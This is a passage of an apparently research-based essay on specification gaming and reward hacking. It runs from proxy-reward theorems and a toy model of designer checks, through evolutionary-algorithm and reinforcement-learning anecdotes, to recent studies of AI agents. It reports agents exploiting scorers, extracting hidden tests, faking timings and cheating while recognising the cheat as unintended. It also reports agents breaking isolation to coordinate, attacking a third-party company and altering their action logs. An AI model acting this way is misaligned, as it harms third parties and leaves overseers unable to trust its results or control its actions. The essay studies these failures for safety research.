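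One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. The proxy gives 1 point per clean room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 points but is worth 2.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 point and is worth 3, so the proxy is hackable. A robot that knows only these two plans will choose the first, which is worse for the owner. If it considers every combination, it will clean all three rooms, which is best by both standards, so in this case a wider search prevents the mistake.

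Their first theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same reward. The theorem still applies if the system is limited to policies that score nearly as high as possible, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

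Safe proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues state in their second theorem that every reward function then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't rank them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state) must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, every reward function ranks the policies in one direction along the line, in the opposite direction, or as equal, so no such proxy is possible.

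*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that a system with the right reward but an inaccurate model of the world can rank policies in the wrong order. If people could see the inaccuracy, this would be a failure of epistemic efficiency. It would not be a specification failure, because the stated goal is correct.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, though the system may never encounter them and the difference in true reward may be tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, and a system counts as hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy would.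 This definition is closer to Arbital's zero point, since both distinguish a missed opportunity from real damage.

### Adding the designers

None of these theorems includes designers who look for bad options in advance. The following model adds them, with invented numbers. A system has 1,000 options. Ten are harmful, and all ten score higher on its goal than the other 990. The designers check some options at random and remove every harmful one they find. The system then examines some or all of the remaining options and takes the highest-scoring one it examined. It fails whenever it examines a harmful option that the designers missed.

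Let m be the share of options that the designers don't check, and s the share that the system examines. Each harmful option has a probability of m × s of being both unchecked and examined. There are ten of them, so

P(failure) ≈ 1 − (1 − m × s)¹⁰

| Options the designers check | Failure rate if the system examines all 1,000 | Failure rate if it examines 50 at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
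| 900 | 65% | 5% |
| 990 | 10% | 0.5% |
| All 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

The weak system fails 40% of the time when the designers check none of the options, even though it misses 95% of them itself. To fail half the time, it would need to examine only about 67 options, or about 670 if the designers check 900.

The 5% figure is for a single search. A weak system might run many times, or in many copies, with a new random sample each time. After 20 such searches, the probability that at least one has failed is nearly 50%. More searches could eventually raise this probability to 65%, but no higher, because that is the chance that the designers missed at least one harmful option.

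This model represents human foresight as the options that designers cover. Designers are likely to leave some options unchecked if the system is uncontainable, but they can also miss some because they run out of time or, like Schmidhuber, consider only plans that appeal to them. They can cover many options without listing them, as the chess novice does by knowing that the program has no arm.

The model also assumes that designers recognise a harmful option when they see one. Suppose they check all 1,000 options but recognise each harmful one only 90% of the time. If the system examines everything, it again fails about 65% of the time. Strong uncontainability could cause such misses, because designers might see a plan and wrongly conclude that it wouldn't work.

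In the model, efficiency affects which options the system finds. Suppose an outsider spots a harmful option that the designers missed. A system examining 50 random options has only a 5% chance of finding it. But an instrumentally efficient system must choose something that scores at least as high as any plan people can think of. Only harmful options score that high, so the system will certainly fail, either by using the loophole the outsider saw or by finding a better one. If nobody can see the remaining harmful options, efficiency doesn't guarantee failure, because the system can satisfy the definition by matching the best harmless plan people know of.

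### If the searches are not random

The failure rates change if the harmful options are similar. Suppose all ten are variants of one trick, and the designers either cover the whole group or miss all of it. If they check 900 options, they miss the group 10% of the time. A system that examines everything then fails 10% of the time instead of 65%, and one that examines 50 options at random fails about 4% of the time. This assumes that designers who find one variant remove them all. If they remove only the variant they saw, as in the heroin story, the next one will take its place.

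Real systems also tend to search in a direction, since training and planning methods usually build on whatever has scored well so far. If this makes the weak system five times as likely to examine each harmful option, its failure rate with 900 options checked rises from 5% to about 22%. But a system that only makes small changes to a familiar design might never reach the harmful options.

The overlap between the two searches can matter even more. If the 50 options the system examines are all among the 900 the designers checked, it never fails. If all 50 are among the 100 they didn't check, it fails about 40% of the time, as often as if the designers had checked nothing. A system that thinks like its designers is closer to the first case, while a less capable system that searches in an unfamiliar way may be closer to the second.

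## Do systems far weaker than humans fail in these ways?

An evolutionary algorithm is a simple search method with no model of the world or of the people who run it. It scores a batch of random designs with a formula called a fitness function, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats the process on the copies for many generations. People could improve on nearly everything it tries. It is a good example of the less competent but unfamiliar kind of search that Yudkowsky thought could still surprise people.

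*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts of such surprises, chosen from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. Some are about good solutions that nobody expected, but many others are about specification failures.

### Falling, jumping and playing dead

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He hoped they would develop limbs or move like snakes, and he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, turning their height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to collapse before scoring began. Before that change, height raised the score and carried no penalty, so evolution increased it, much as Yudkowsky's account of edge instantiation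 would predict.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started lowest. Some of the next creatures improved on earlier jumps nearly tenfold, which surprised him until he watched them. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. The new score ruled out standing still, but a tall body was still the easiest way to score, so a similar strategy replaced the first. This is an example of a nearest unblocked strategy, and it came from a program that had no information that the score had been changed.

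Charles Ofria's experiment looks more like a treacherous turn. He was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. He found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied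 faster than its ancestors.

These organisms had no knowledge of Ofria or his purposes, so they met none of Arbital's conditions for a treacherous turn. His test produced the behaviour by deleting fast copiers that copied quickly during the test and leaving those that did not. A test that removes the organisms it detects can select for behaviour that passes the test, without any planning by the organisms.

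Another anecdote resembles Yudkowsky's imaginary tic-tac-toe player that wins by reaching outside the game. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The network had no information about computer memory, but it could choose any square, and evolution kept the moves that won.

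### The boat and the radio

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to earn more reward. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly. They assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced, although the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around it.

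The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, and thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. They did not report trying any of these remedies on the game.

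The agent's high score doesn't make it efficient relative to people, since the human players may have been trying to race. The loop also doesn't seem beyond human imagination. The designers made an assumption about the score and, like Schmidhuber, did not look for a way to break it. But Lehman and colleagues warn that people often overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, so the fact that a loophole looks obvious now is weak evidence that its designers should have seen it.

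The failure can also occur in physical hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. He wanted it to work without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The evolutionary algorithm could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Random transistor circuits rarely oscillate, so to get evolution started, Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

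Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Layzell had foreseen one version of this failure. British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz, so he gave no credit for frequency at or below 60 Hz, in case his equipment mistook the hum for oscillation. The circuits used a different outside signal, stray radio waves. A simulation would probably have prevented this, because experimenters simulate only the parts of the environment they consider relevant, and few would include stray radio waves. The real laboratory gave a very simple search more options than its designer had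 listed. Bird and Layzell proposed no fix, and noted that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would lose the possible benefits of unconventional designs.

### What the lists leave out

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a longer list of such cases, which had around 60 examples according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. In another, an agent learning a grasping task from human judgements hovered between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had succeeded.

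These examples show that weak systems can fail, but not how often they do. Nobody has counted the experiments in which an equally carelessly specified goal worked well. The post that introduced the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limited it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post reports a number of new submissions after the list attracted attention, so the list's growth partly reflects publicity.

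Selection can also hide failures. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish the experiment that worked and leave out the exploits they fixed along the way. They think a mismatch between the intended and the actual goal is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, but they had asked for surprises. Even Layzell's 20 runs don't provide a failure rate for the radio trick, because he and Bird don't say how many of the ten unsuccessful runs involved it.

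### Giving agents more ability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how ability affects the failure by training agents of different strengths on the same faulty proxy rewards. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy and then scored the agent on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

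| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
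| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. Its designers want short commutes but reward average speed. Small networks merge their cars, which slows the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The cars on the highway greatly outnumber the stopped ones, so average speed rises, but average commute time also rises because some passengers never arrive. The change is abrupt, and tests of only the smaller networks would have given little warning of it, so this is a context disaster even though the agent can only adjust the speed of simulated cars.

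Some of the five failures are less clear than others. In the glucose task, larger networks protected the patient's health better but used more insulin, so this counts as a failure only for a patient who puts cost first. In the Riverraid task with a penalty for shooting, larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they earned more points under the true reward as well. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

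The type of ability also mattered. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell, though this proxy is not among the five failures. In a traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same, so stronger agents didn't always do harm by scoring higher on the proxy.

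The proxies also did not have to be obviously bad. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even under policies that had already started to exploit the proxy. The correlation was negative only when average speed replaced commute time.

### Curves for overoptimisation

Language models that learn from human feedback fail more gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system optimises harder against a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used these as proxies.

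They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The average gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

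R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. In both cases, the gold score rises to a peak and then declines.

The formulas also show how far optimisation must go before a system does worse than it would with none. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gold score peaked at 1,000 samples, it would not return to its starting level until about 50 billion. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, a developer could reach that point by training for about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. Both calculations assume that the curves hold well beyond the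 peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then used it to accurately predict the gold scores for up to 60,000 before running that experiment. They could not have said which responses would score highest on the proxy, but they knew roughly how much those responses would fall short. Predicting the shortfall didn't prevent it, because the system still selected whichever response the proxy scored highest, but such a prediction could help a developer decide when to stop.

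A more accurate goal helped, as larger proxies generally led to higher peaks in the gold score and slower declines afterwards. The size of the language model being optimised mattered much less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both.

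This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks did more harm. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues compared the two models after similar amounts of optimisation, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger networks could also learn strategies that the smaller ones could not. If so, greater capability makes a system riskier when it lets the system search further, but not by itself.

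If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would not fall, as in the normal model of choosing the best of N options. Gao and colleagues suspect that it falls because optimisation produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

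### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The formula from reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The general shape is therefore better established than the exact formula. In these experiments, models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, so a weaker system can be more likely to exploit a crude error in its goal.

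Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, they prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

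where σ is the spread of true quality among responses and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, and the logarithm grows very slowly as data accumulates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold score that each proxy could achieve rose almost exactly in line with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% as the number of comparisons increases 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. They left using human judges and training the language model itself to future work.

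Their proof also suggests why the true score falls in practice. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward, given the data. Extra optimisation against this proxy may not raise the average true reward, but it cannot lower it, because a higher average proxy score always means a higher average true reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that do not score responses this way.

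### Are these ordinary bugs?

A sceptic could reply that most of these cases are programming mistakes, which engineers routinely find and fix, and some of the anecdotes support this. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, scored each repair by the number of tests it passed. When researchers asked it to fix a sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the faulty test then gave every candidate a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually produced working repairs in every GenProg case.

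Krakovna and colleagues respond that a simulator bug is one case of a wider problem, in which designers make assumptions about a task that the system can violate. Someone who asks an AI to optimise real traffic might assume, probably without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. And several of the failures involved no malfunction. CoastRunners awarded points as programmed, Sims's creatures fell under simulated gravity, and Layzell's circuits received real radio waves.

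The sceptic's view also doesn't explain why so many of the results are extreme. An evolutionary search for better optical systems produced a design twice as good as earlier ones, but with a lens more than 20 metres thick. The specification didn't limit thickness, so there was no faulty line of code. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts this kind of result when a goal omits something that competes for resources. Gao and colleagues note that their own curves look very similar to the ones Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found in toy environments. Unrelated bugs would be unlikely to produce a curve that still held with 60 times as many samples.

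But extreme results are only a tendency, since four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty proxies did no harm as the networks grew. The number of attempts needed to patch a failure also varies. Sims needed one change to stop his creatures from falling, while Ofria needed three attempts to patch a different problem. William Punch helped a group of physicists search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms with an evolutionary algorithm, which placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next run's result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

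## Do today's AI agents fail without being efficient?

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are mostly large language models connected to software that lets them run programs, edit files and browse the web, often for hours or days without help. They are far more capable than an evolutionary algorithm, and they can usually describe what their users want. But people can predict some of the agents' errors and name better plans than the ones the agents follow, so the agents are not efficient relative to humans.

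### Two research papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model normally receives. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent's goal was to write a paper worthy of a leading conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

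The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments on rented hardware. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

A person watching could have corrected some of the agents' mistakes. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent made the opposite mistake, spending all its money in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

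An instrumentally efficient agent would not have needed this advice. The definition refers to the agent's own goal, so an agent that only wanted to finish quickly would have made no mistake by stopping early. But Kirgis and colleagues think the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from text written by people, who work more slowly.

The agents' estimates were also predictably too high. In their self-reviews, they mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the researchers rejected outright, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. Anyone who knew this could have improved the estimates by lowering them. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested also expected to succeed far more often than they did.

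Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. None of this would explain the unspent budgets, which the agents' logs record.

Before the experiments, twelve of the coauthors predicted what would happen, though not all of them answered every question. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and seven of eleven expected them to cherry-pick their results, but the agents did neither. They gave up their more marketable claims when tests failed, and they reported negative results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward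 hacking.

These experts could foresee some of the agents' errors, which is enough to rule out efficiency, but they couldn't foresee everything the agents would do. Both graders noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so the surprises came less from the agents' ideas than from how well the agents carried them out. The study also shows that an inefficient agent can do badly without any specification failure, because these two papers were poor whether or not they misled anyone.

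### One model, three measurements

Reward hacking is much more common on tasks with an automatic score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the result depended on how METR treated cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task disallows.

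| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

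In the notation of the unforeseen maximum, the last row is roughly how the model did on U, the score the test awards, and the first row is closer to how it did on V, what the test's designers wanted. The first row may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. A long horizon wouldn't make a model efficient, because it could succeed at some very long tasks half the time and still make mistakes that a person would catch on short ones.

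In one task, the model used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The designers probably hid the tests and the code because they foresaw that a model might use them to cheat, but they missed the ways it could get to them.

### How o3 cheated

METR had described the same behaviour a year earlier. Most of the examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly.

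On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, METR counted hacks in 39 of o3's 128 runs, including all 21 runs of one task. On HCAST, a broader set of tasks, it found only 8 in 1,087 runs. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, though the tasks may also have been harder.

It is unclear whether METR could have listed these strategies beforehand. It had tried the tasks on people and on other AI agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating, but those trials gave little warning. The people could earn money from a high score, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. Programmers can certainly think of changing a timer or copying an answer, but these people either didn't think of it or chose not to.

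METR's staff probably could not have predicted the exact code o3 would use, but they wouldn't have needed to. Keeping the timer and the answers out of the model's reach would have blocked many versions of the exploit at once. The chess novice is safe from the chess program in much the same way.

Many of o3's attempts also failed. In one task it often assumed that the files included the answers and wrote code to read them, but the answers weren't there. A person who had looked through the files could have known that this code would fail. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training may have instilled the habit.

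### Loopholes that researchers planted

In some newer tests, the designers know the strategy in advance because they built it into the test. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, the model is a customer-service agent that must send each customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers. In another, the model has to summarise articles, but one file is empty and the automatic check covers only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the code for the check and made up a summary.

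Every leading model the researchers tested exploited the loopholes at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often. The researchers included loopholes that take little skill to use so that they could compare weak and strong models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of solutions judged to be reward hacking, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. The share was more than half for five of the seven agents.

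These tests show that an agent can fail by using a strategy its designers had fully described beforehand, if they leave that strategy available and the score rewards it. The tests don't show how often ordinary tasks contain such loopholes.

Conversely, a failure can be harmless but very hard to predict. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, Rogero (2026) recounts how several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward model it had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so training made those answers more common, and OpenAI then used some of them to train later models. Few people would have predicted this problem, but anyone could see it by reading the answers. It came from an unnoticed flaw in the scoring and didn't require superior intelligence.

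### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

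The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

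Within hours, the agents had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained this way, so they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate. According to METR, the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

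As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so the agents' first method would have worked. They had inferred the check from the published ExploitGym paper. Anyone at OpenAI who knew how the scorer was configured could have predicted this error, so the agents were not epistemically efficient relative to those people. An outsider who had read only the paper might have made the same mistake.

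Other errors were visible without inside knowledge. The agents worked hard to alter the records of their actions but made no apparent effort to alter their recorded reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. Some edited logs that they had already concluded did not matter. Several crashed their own systems during experiments. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer in the period METR studied. Evidently, a group of agents can do serious damage to a third party while following a plan that people could improve on.

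OpenAI could have listed part of this in advance, because METR had reported models tampering with scorers a year before. Rogero, citing a talk by OpenAI staff, writes that OpenAI's agents had been passing messages through an internal system for over two months, although the company didn't notice until that system crashed in early July. The step from cheating on a test to attacking another company for information about the scorer was harder to anticipate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild". She is more familiar with such behaviour than most people, though one expert's surprise doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

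Cooperation also gave the agents options that none had alone. METR describes several things the group achieved that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, often because some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments. Testing one agent alone would therefore have missed much of what happened, as in a context disaster of the "more options" kind. The group gained these options without any individual agent having to become more intelligent.

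The findings are limited because OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions in advance, and could redact non-public information. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Do more capable agents cheat more often?

If reward hacking required efficiency, models as flawed as these would hardly ever do it. It might still become more common as they improve, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. The study compared successive models on five sets of agent tasks, counting only tasks that every model in a comparison had apparently passed. Up to the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the rate of reward hacking rose from one model to the next, with some exceptions. The study presents this as a description of the releases,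 not a property of the models, because the rates also depend on how much opportunity each task gives for cheating.

Results from other comparisons differ. Rogero cites a report from the coding company Cursor in which more capable models hacked more often, except for the GPT models. More capable models also hacked more often on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except for the Claude models, but they hacked less on another benchmark, SpecBench. Rogero concludes that the evidence on frequency is mixed but that the hacks have become more sophisticated.

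The kind of training seems to affect how often models exploit loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning on problems that require reasoning. The second model exploited loopholes more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of this training uses coding problems. Some of the models without the extra training couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. A system thus needs some ability before it can fail in these ways, but much less than a human expert has.

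Models may also be more inclined to cheat when they cannot solve a task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested coding models, none from the GPT series, on difficult problems they had not seen before. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching a project's history for the official solution, even though the researchers had removed the usual leaks. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The Hugging Face incident likewise began with agents whose tasks were impossible.

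The pattern has exceptions. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed for days without cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, a classification task with no signal to learn from produced the least reward hacking, at 16.3%.

If inability encourages cheating, greater ability should reduce it on some tasks but not on others. A model that can reach a pass mark honestly doesn't need a loophole, but when the score has no upper limit, a loophole may beat any honest solution. o3's program appeared to run faster than any real program could, so a better programmer would have had just as much to gain from interfering with the timer. This may be another reason o3 hacked more often on RE-Bench than on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail, although METR doesn't propose this explanation and its figures can't be used to test it.

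### "It will understand what we mean"

A common objection to MIRI's examples is that they describe a machine too stupid to understand what people mean. METR's 2025 report accepts this explanation for older cases. The CoastRunners agent had no information about boat races, so it could not have inferred that it was meant to finish one. Modern language models have learned a great deal about human intentions, and on this view they will stop failing this way as their understanding improves.

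Some evidence supports this view. o3 cheated in fewer than 1% of its HCAST runs, and the agents that wrote the two research papers reported their failures honestly. Better understanding should also help when a model has merely misread an instruction.

But o3 often understood that its hacks were not what the user intended. After it produced the plan for the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it consistently said that its hacks were what the user intended. METR asked only afterwards, so o3 might not have recognised the problem until it was asked.

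METR therefore also tried giving o3 instructions beforehand, on a task where it had planned to hack in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended, still 80% when asked not to cheat, and 70% when asked not to reward hack. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but a model that merely hadn't considered the designer's wishes should have changed its behaviour much more.

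The Hugging Face incident provides stronger evidence because, according to METR, the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical before they joined it. They reasoned that joining would help the group's work on cheating.

METR says models may treat some tests, especially tests of hacking ability, as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. Rogero quotes the researcher Kunvar Thaman, who found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes and thought that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A clearer understanding of the task might prevent such cases, but not those in which the model has already said that its plan goes against the user's wishes.

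The objection holds only if a system that knows V will act on it, and according to the orthogonality thesis it need not. A model's knowledge of V may still be useful to designers, who could try to train a model on its own judgements of what is unwanted.

### Do these systems want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a model cheats against its users' wishes because it wants reward. During reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, so that whatever computation led to a high reward becomes more likely to happen again. The network can change in this way without ever representing the reward or having a goal of increasing it.

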